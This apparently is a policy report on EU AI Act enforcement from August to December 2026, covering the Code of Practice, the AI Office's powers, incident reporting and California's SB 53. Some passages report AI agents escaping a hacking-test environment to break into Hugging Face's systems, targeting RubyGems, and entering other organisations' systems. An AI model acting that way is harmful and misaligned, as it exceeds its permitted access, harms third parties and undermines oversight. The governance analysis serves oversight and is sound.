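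The new approval rules also followed a reorganisation of Meta's AI work. Bloomberg described Muse Spark as the first model since Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began a multibillion-dollar overhaul to catch up with competitors. Wang runs the laboratory created in that overhaul. Meta therefore seems to have given the job of approving releases to the executive who already ran AI development, rather than creating an independent post.

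### Refusal and capacity

Meta has dealt with EU regulators for as long as Google has, under the same laws on privacy, competition and online platforms. According to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), the Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to keep WhatsApp open to competing AI chatbots for free until the Commission finishes an investigation.

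This experience may have made it easier for Meta to refuse to sign. The Code offers a ready-made way to show compliance, which is most useful to a company with few specialists in EU law. Meta could write its own explanations and answer extra requests from the AI Office. Its refusal is better evidence of confidence, or of a dislike of the text, than of an inability to comply.

But a company with experience of regulators can still reduce the influence of the people who review risks. Huang, in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases*, reported that Meta had spent a decade building privacy checks into product development after high-profile breaches. Executives then reduced the privacy teams' power over launches because they thought the reviews took too long, although Meta still had the staff and the expertise. Meta could also reduce the authority of the Director of Alignment and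 Risk.

### What Meta avoided by refusing

A critic could reply that Meta's ability to comply is irrelevant, because refusing to sign let it avoid promises that a regulator could check. A signatory sends its Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office, which can hold the company to the processes they describe.

Meta has publicly made some of the same commitments, but not to any specific party. If it abolished the director's post next year, it would have to record the change in its change log and publish a justification. Under the Code, a signatory would also have to explain the change to the AI Office, which could ask whether the remaining arrangement was suitable. The Commission could still investigate Meta under Article 55. But that article does not require any particular post, so the Commission would have to argue that Meta was assessing or reducing its risks inadequately without the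 director.

The critic is right about internal organisation, where the Code adds most to the Act. The argument is weaker for the risks of the models themselves, which Meta has to assess and reduce whether or not it signs. By refusing, Meta avoided commitments about who makes its decisions, but it can expect more requests from the AI Office than a signatory would, and closer questions about the results.

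### Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories. GPAI Safeguards, a less reliable source, also lists Baidu and ByteDance as absent and reports that none of the four engaged with the Code. None of them seems to have explained why, whereas Meta gave reasons that others can test. Their silence could as easily reflect a lack of staff as an objection to the text.

Some Chinese companies appear to accept that the AI Act applies to them. The AI Accountability Lab found training summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and MiniMax, and a company has little reason to complete the EU's form for a model it does not offer in the EU. The summaries from Tencent and MiniMax received better grades than Meta's, while DeepSeek's was among the worst. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) makes clear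 that releasing a model openly does not remove the duty to publish a summary.

The position of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu is less certain. They are not on the list of providers with summaries or the list of those whose summaries are missing, and the second list is preliminary. Their duties depend on whether they have placed a model on the EU market. This is easy to establish if a company sells access to European customers, but harder if it posts a model online and a European business downloads it. Any duties under Article 55 also depend on whether the model passed the systemic-risk threshold, which outsiders may have to estimate.

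Even the companies that published summaries have revealed little about their compliance capacity. The form covers training data and has no question about who at DeepSeek or ByteDance decides that a model is safe enough to release.

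## The first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

From 2 August 2026, the AI Office could compel companies to answer its questions and could fine those that broke the AI Act. For the first four months, it mostly asked questions. An incident at OpenAI in July had already tested the duty to report serious incidents quickly. Meeting that duty depends heavily on how a company organises itself.

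### The powers that began on 2 August

The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, so no national regulator can make up for what it misses. Its powers are the same for signatories and non-signatories. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them by article:

- requests for documents and information (Article 91);
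- evaluations of a model, with access to it where necessary (Article 92);
- corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market (Article 93); and
- fines (Article 101).

The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Foo gives figures of up to 7% in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but that maximum is for banned uses of AI.

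When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets it demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators examine. OpenAI's outside assessors, by contrast, had to negotiate their access and accept less than an employee has.

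The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the most experienced testers because they already work with the developers.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can investigate without opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

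Evaluations test what a model can do, so documents and interviews are more useful for finding out who approved its release. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but he found them more complicated than the title implied. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

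Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the contents to Euractiv two days later. She said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside; and
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

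The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright.

On 31 July, Borak (2026) predicted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office would begin with widespread problems such as safety and security, and the choice of subjects fits that prediction. None of Virkkunen's four subjects is how a company allocates responsibility internally. The third comes closest, since a full answer would have to explain who reads an outside recommendation and who can act on it. The requests are not public, and the extra questions on Article 55 may have gone further.

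A company that ignores a simple request does not immediately face a fine, but the Commission can send a second request, and the company can be liable if it fails to answer that one. Misleading answers also carry a risk of fines (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

### Later requests and the conflicting dates

News reports give at least three dates for the first use of the new powers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, writes that the Commission sent the requests on 1 September, but TIC's en la Web describes 1 September as the day the Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing. Mätzler's date for the sending is the most reliable, because he deals with the Office on behalf of providers and Virkkunen had already discussed the requests in August.

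The third date is 14 October, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had then asked both companies about incidents in which their models entered other organisations' systems. Virkkunen described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects as the August requests, so the article may describe those requests, a separate round about the incidents, or both.

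By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies further questions, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

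The November questions cover a company's organisation in more depth than the subjects Virkkunen described in August. OpenAI could answer a question about security with a list of technical controls, but to explain how its risk assessment changed after an incident, it would probably have to describe who reviewed the failure and who approved the new practice.

### Whether signatories were treated differently

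The Commission had promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and warned non-signatories to expect more questions. The public record of the first months shows no clear difference in how it treated the two groups.

On copyright, it chose companies based on what they had failed to publish or answer. It then listed 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had not signed. The others probably included some signatories, since several models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to lack a training summary.

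Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received a request about safety because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue, for example through the Signatory Taskforce, so signing may have spared some of them a formal letter. But the only recipients named in the reports are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code, and the Commission had an obvious reason to question them whether or not they had signed.

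Signing had not guaranteed equal cooperation before August either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model that had raised concerns about hacking. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it received access if needed once its powers began. Both companies had made the same commitments, so the Commission could not have predicted from their signatures which would open its model first.

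### Commitment 9 and its deadlines

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories also agree to give the people who track and report incidents resources that match the severity of the incident and the model's part in it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's published reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company's lawyers less reason to delay one.

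The Code sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face incident.

| Type of harm | Initial report | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Unlikely, since Hugging Face contained the attack |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The best fit |
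| Death of a person | 10 days | No reported death |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Possible, if the intrusion seriously damaged property or violated people's rights |

After the initial report, the signatory updates the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

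The five-day category matters because the Act's general definition of a serious incident covers the other harms in the table but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A non-signatory whose model broke into another company's computers could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody was hurt and nothing was seriously damaged, an argument a signatory would find much harder to make.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

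In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It published an account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

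OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its incident. Foo quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" and would provide more information. The official gave no dates, but OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July if "public" refers to the company's own announcement, or by 16 July if it refers to Hugging Face's account.

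Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it realised that its own models were responsible. If it realised this on or after 16 July, any notice before its announcement on 21 July was in time. If it knew on 12 July, the deadline was 17 July, and a notice on 20 July would have been three days late. None of these accounts gives the date of that discovery or identifies who at OpenAI made it, and an outsider would need both facts to judge the company's reporting process.

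高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission official's statement contradicts his account of how the EU learned of the incident, though the official was not reported to be answering him. Both men may have been describing what they knew, since a confidential notice to the Commission does not reach members of the Parliament, who may well have read about the incident on OpenAI's website.

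Benifei's second point is stronger. In July the duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine a company for failing to report. OpenAI's notice is therefore modest evidence of compliance capacity, since someone at the company knew whom to tell and had permission to do so. It was also an easy test, because the victim had already published its account and called the police, which left OpenAI little hope of keeping the incident quiet.

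### Whether the Act covered the incident

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases. The Act exempts the research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that it was unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under the Act for it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If every model involved had been unreleased, a provider would have had a stronger case for not reporting the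 incident.

The Code partly fills this gap, because Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", including development. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised more than the Act clearly requires, while Meta has not. This is one of the few places where signing may change a company's obligations to the AI Office. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act, so it might be unable to penalize a signatory that did not report a serious incident involving an unreleased model.

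### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

By September, two other OpenAI incidents had become known, and the company had formally reported neither. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes them. In the first, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. In the second, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

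A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Outside researchers, however, had made the incident public. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face incident, the most severe of the known cases.

That reading may be legally correct. The Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to count as serious, and using a website as a forum is a nuisance rather than an obvious disaster. But the company is the first to decide whether an incident is serious, and the regulator may never hear of incidents the company considers minor. Earlier that month the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

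On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. The framework would add to OpenAI's compliance capacity and is closer in subject to Commitment 9 than the company's other policy changes after July. But the announcement came days after the researchers' disclosure, so public embarrassment explains its timing at least as well as EU law does.

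Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission confirmed that Anthropic had notified it beforehand, but the date of that notice is not public, as with OpenAI.

### Staff and expertise at the AI Office

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Two months later, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). This is probably the same unit. McNeil reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people. If all of them had joined that unit on top of the 36, it would have more than doubled by late September. More likely, some went to other parts of the Office, had not yet started, or were already counted in the 36.

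If 36 people were divided among the 5 to 15 providers that the safety chapter's drafters had in mind, each provider would have between two and seven supervisors. These supervisors also have to evaluate models, read Model Reports and follow up incidents. By comparison, more than 80 Microsoft employees contributed to one rewrite of the company's internal AI standard.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in testing and evaluating models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office and had held its first meeting by early August. These experts can judge whether a biology test was hard enough, but judging whether a chief risk officer is really independent of the head of research takes skills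 closer to those of an auditor or a bank supervisor.

The Office now has the checklist for that job in the European Commission's October study of Commitment 8. Staff could compare it with the responsibilities each signatory describes in its Framework, then ask for minutes of a particular release decision. One or two people could do this for all the frontier signatories in a few months. The review would reveal missing roles and records, but even well-kept minutes may not show that everyone knew the chief executive had already decided.

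### Complaints and whistleblowers

Employees are more likely to know that. The Office launched a Whistleblower Tool for people who work with providers, as the safety chapter's drafters had recommended. It also launched a Complaint Tool for the public and a channel for businesses that build on a provider's model.

The three channels cover different kinds of complaint. A business that builds on a model can complain about poor documentation, but it will rarely know who approved the release. The European Commission describes the public Complaint Tool as a channel for reporting alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. Only the Whistleblower Tool is likely to bring in reports that a company overruled its safety staff or gave its testers four days instead of twenty.

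The usefulness of the AI Office's reporting channel depends on whether people trust it. The Office promises confidentiality, but on a small safety team, only three people may have known about a particular test, and their manager could guess which of them made the report. Measure 8.3 of the Code does not separately prohibit retaliation against that person. The Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received.

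### Criticism of the pace and resources

According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. His criticism was more than routine opposition, since he belongs to the same party as the Commission's president.

The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than four times the reported size of the evaluation unit, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

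In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. Its main argument, as Uuk summarises it, is that the EU should learn to verify providers' claims, for example about how much computing power they use and what their evaluations found, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. By then, the only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information.

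Mätzler, who saw enforcement from the providers' side, is more positive. He wrote that the Office "has done its homework" and that its cooperative approach before August had given providers time to prepare. Four months is also a short time to complete an investigation. The criticism of the Office's resources is more convincing than the criticism of its pace, because a larger staff would help whatever approach it took.

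### How weak checking lowers the value of a signature

A signature is evidence of compliance capacity only if a company without that capacity risks losing something by signing. That risk depends largely on how likely the lack of capacity is to be discovered.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, for example, could face a fine of up to €300 million. An independent risk office with its own testers might cost it €10 million a year. If the chance of the maximum fine in any year is 1%, the expected fine is €3 million a year, and the company saves money by signing the Code and not setting up the office. The office is cheaper only if the chance exceeds about 3.3%.

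The figures are invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation, its customers and the danger itself. But the chance of a fine over internal roles may be very low. The Act requires no particular post, and the Commission would have to learn how a company had assigned these roles before it could argue that this had led to poor risk management.

Weak checking also hurts companies that do the safety work. If Anthropic and a careless competitor both sign and the Office examines neither, customers and governments cannot use the signature to tell them apart. The careful company still benefits from its safety work, but it gains no extra trust from signing.

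If the AI Office reviewed one release decision by each signatory every year, and removed companies that couldn't explain how they made theirs, staying on the list would be stronger evidence of compliance capacity than joining it, even with few fines. The Commission has not explained why eight small firms left the list before August 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever removed a company for poor compliance.

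### What confidential cooperation may hide

Some checking may already happen in private. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, and Virkkunen's "very close dialogue" with some providers lasted for months before the first formal request. A company may have corrected a weakness after a private discussion without the public knowing.

The Commission has good reasons for secrecy. A Model Report may describe how to misuse a model, and companies would share less if competitors could read it. The Commission's regulation protects business secrets in formal proceedings, and even a company facing a fine has only limited access to evidence that others supplied.

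The absence of a formal request is therefore hard to interpret. A signatory that received none in August may have already satisfied the Office, or the Office may not have reached it yet. The signatory that received the most questions may have received them because it disclosed the most. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance similarly complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident came from the company responsible.

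Secrecy also makes the EU's influence harder to trace. In September a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. OpenAI's public explanations for its new rules do not mention those conversations. The Commission may have asked for some of the changes or only heard about them in advance.

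## Comparing the companies and isolating the EU's effect

The table compares what seven companies have published about the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 of the Code and about who approves a release. "Before" marks arrangements described in a public document by 10 July 2025, when the European Commission published the Code, and "After" marks those first described in a later document. The signatures come from the Commission's list. Few companies use the Code's terms for roles, so the table gives the nearest equivalents.

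| Company | Signature | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance | Release approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full | Safety and Security Committee (before); board of the Irish subsidiary (after) | Chief executive (before) | Safety Advisory Group (before); legal department (after) | Compliance reviews, nobody named (after) | Chief executive or designee (before) |
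| Anthropic | Full | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (before) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (before) | Responsible Scaling Officer (before) | Yearly outside review of procedures (before) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (before) |
| Google | Full | Unknown | Unknown | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, nobody named (after) | Unknown | Unnamed "governance function" (date unknown) |
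| Microsoft | Full | Board (before) | Executive Officers (before) | Chief Responsible AI Officer (date unknown) | Internal audit (before) | Executive Officers or delegates (before) |
| Amazon | Full | Unknown | Senior vice-president for the model team (before) | Testing team, Chief Security Officer and lawyers (before) | Unknown | Senior leadership (before) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Unknown | Unnamed risk owners (before) | Unnamed risk owners (after) | Compliance reviews, nobody named (before) | Unknown |
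| Meta | None | Board, in general terms (after) | Chief AI Officer (after) | Director of Alignment and Risk (after) | Governance function, leader unnamed (after) | Unnamed leadership team (before); Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk (after) |

Before the Code came out, four of the five full signatories had published a rule on who approves a release, and broadly the same people still decide. The clearest new role at any signatory is that of OpenAI's Irish board.

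Meta, which signed no part of the Code, has the most entries marked "after". This is probably because it had named almost nobody in February 2025, whereas Anthropic had filled most of the roles long before, and not because refusing the Code led to more new roles than signing it. Meta's new posts cannot be an effect of signing, but the AI Act may have influenced them, because Article 55 applies to Meta too.

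The "after" entries probably overstate how much was new, because an arrangement may be older than the first document that mentions it, as Google's legal reviews almost certainly are. The "unknown" entries describe only the public record, and the AI Office can probably fill some of those gaps because it has the signatories' unredacted Frameworks.

### Which measures already had precedents

Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one, and four more later joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept the promise.

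In July 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues published a more detailed comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, through Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. For each safety measure in the Code's third draft, they looked for matching passages in the public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether any company complied with the law.

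This is good evidence that the Code is based mostly on ideas that some developers had already adopted. It is weaker evidence about what developers in general were doing, because five companies out of more than a dozen can still be a minority. A matching passage may also be only a promise. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy found late and incomplete evaluations, but the policy would still have counted as a precedent.

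Precedents for the Code's measures can mislead when they come from different companies, as the allocation of responsibility shows. By July 2025, each of the Code's four responsibilities had a public precedent: OpenAI's board committee for oversight, xAI's planned risk owners for ownership, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for monitoring, and Microsoft's internal audit for assurance. A list of precedents organised by measure would have had no gaps. But of the seven companies in the table, only Microsoft had published a role for internal audit, and a company with risk owners might have had nobody to check on them. The Code's detailed arrangement requires all four roles in the same company, with monitoring separate from research and product development.

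California's legislature reached a similar view in the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It recognised that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary best practice, but found that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. It gave this as the reason for a legal duty.

### What SB 53 requires

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than twelve weeks after the Code came out, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

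A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not mention a risk officer, a board committee or an internal auditor.

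However, SB 53 makes the company's own rules enforceable. If a large developer breaks its framework, only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. If the framework requires the chief risk officer to approve every release, a launch without that approval violates California law. In the EU, the Commission would have to show that skipping the approval breached the AI Act, but it could then impose a much larger fine.

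SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Frameworks published since January 2026 are therefore somewhat better evidence of what companies do than the earlier voluntary documents.

| Subject | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
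| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control |
| Internal roles | Four defined responsibilities | Whatever governance practices the company chooses |
| Report on a new model | Unredacted, to the AI Office | Public, with redactions allowed |
| A model hacks another company and nobody is hurt | Initial report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Report only in special cases |
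| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Its absence is one example of a healthy risk culture | Illegal |

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore fit the Code's definition of a serious incident more easily than California's.

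California goes further than the Code on companies' internal use of models. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

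SB 53's whistleblower rules are much firmer than the Code's. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

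If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections apply to employees based in California (METR, 2026). Many of the leading developers' safety staff work there, so if a developer adds a reporting channel in 2026, SB 53 is a more likely cause than the Code.

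### One document for two laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely combines the EU Code with California's SB 53. It uses "systemic" risk to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. Its definition of loss of control covers being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, which follows the Code. It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which follows SB 53. OpenAI treats the Code's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document.

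Dividing the credit for OpenAI's whole framework between the EU and California would be arbitrary, because either set of rules could have led to a document of this kind. If the EU had abandoned the Code in 2025, OpenAI would still have needed a public framework for California, and if California had rejected SB 53, the company would still have needed a Framework for the AI Office. Removing either set of rules would have changed only part of the text.

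Some of the companies' measures would probably not exist without the EU. OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to give its Irish board oversight of systemic risk, or to bring manipulation back into its published framework. Microsoft would probably not have adopted its one-third test for fine-tuned models. OpenAI's lower thresholds for severe harm and its promise to publish material changes within 30 days show California's influence.

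Some changes could come from either California's SB 53 or the Code. For example, both require yearly framework reviews, which Microsoft has switched to. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices, so a company could follow parts of the Code to comply with it.

This overlap is partly deliberate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in American and international rules for frontier developers, including a regularly updated safety framework. It also notes that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A company, a state and the EU may therefore have the same rule because each copied an earlier company policy.

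The causes will soon be harder to separate. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to METR. The auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. If OpenAI appoints a head of safety audit in 2027, the Code, the Illinois law and the White House Accord will all be plausible reasons.

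### What only the EU asks for

The best evidence of an EU effect would be an arrangement that a company needs only for the Code. The unredacted Model Report is the strongest candidate. California lets a developer remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from its public report if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. By contrast, a signatory of the Code must give the AI Office the unredacted report unless national security law prevents it.

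The EU report also covers more. Under European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), it must include:

- a description of how the company decided to proceed;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions the company gives the model; and
- a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months.

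SB 53 requires a company to summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework, but does not require it to explain how it made the decision.

These duties could strengthen a safety team. The random samples make it harder for a company to present only the reassuring results, because AI Office staff can read what the model produced. The six-month description requires the people who write the report to find out what the research department is planning. If the head of research had kept those plans from the safety staff, the Code would give the safety staff a reason to insist on seeing them.

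But the Model Report, the EU's most distinctive requirement, is confidential, so outsiders have very little evidence of whether any of this has happened. A company could have appointed three people to compile Model Reports and given them access to every release meeting, and its public framework might look the same as before.

Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can also help separate the EU's effect from that of California's SB 53, because normally only the EU's systemic-risk rules apply to them. If a developer gave such a model the same tests and approvals as its largest models, SB 53 could not be the reason, though the company's own policy might be.

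### The White House commitments as a precedent

Before the Code, the best-known pledge by AI companies was a set of eight commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the 16 companies that made these commitments had kept them.

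The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company and indicator, they searched for public evidence from the company up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described and 0 if they did not, which produced 480 scores.

The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. All 16 had made the same pledge, so nobody could have predicted from the pledge which companies would score high or low.

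Other facts predicted the scores better. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. All of the six except Meta later signed the whole Code. Meta's case shows that a company with a fairly good record on one pledge would not necessarily accept the next.

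A low score may reflect secrecy more than inaction. A company might protect its weights well but publish nothing about how, since the details could help a thief. Some indicators are also easy to meet. One is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is judged only from the company's own documents. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before 2023.

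The Code corrects some of the faults that Wang and colleagues identified in the White House commitments. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them, whereas the Code's signatories report to a regulator that can ask questions and impose fines under the AI Act. Wang and colleagues also recommended commitments that the public can verify, including a report on what each company did and whether it would have done so anyway. The Code does little to meet that recommendation because most reporting goes only to the AI Office.

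### Independent ratings

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The nine did not include Microsoft or Amazon. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signature | Overall score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Full | 2.28 | C |
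| Google DeepMind | Full | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | None | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Full | 0.33 | F |

The four full signatories average 1.82, about twice the 0.89 of the four companies that signed nothing. But Mistral, a full signatory, has the lowest score, and Meta scores twice as high as xAI. With so few companies, one more signatory like Mistral would narrow the gap between the averages considerably.

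The comparison is also partly circular, because signing the Code is one of the index's 37 indicators, under information sharing. Part of a signatory's higher grade may therefore come from the signature itself. One indicator can't explain a gap this large, but a fair test of what signatures predict would exclude that indicator.

Mistral is a European company whose leading models might fall under the AI Act without meeting SB 53's thresholds for compute and revenue, so it could have shown what the Code achieves on its own. The reviewers recommended that it publish a full safety framework and governance structure. But the Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Framework only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore have sent the AI Office a good Framework and still failed the index.

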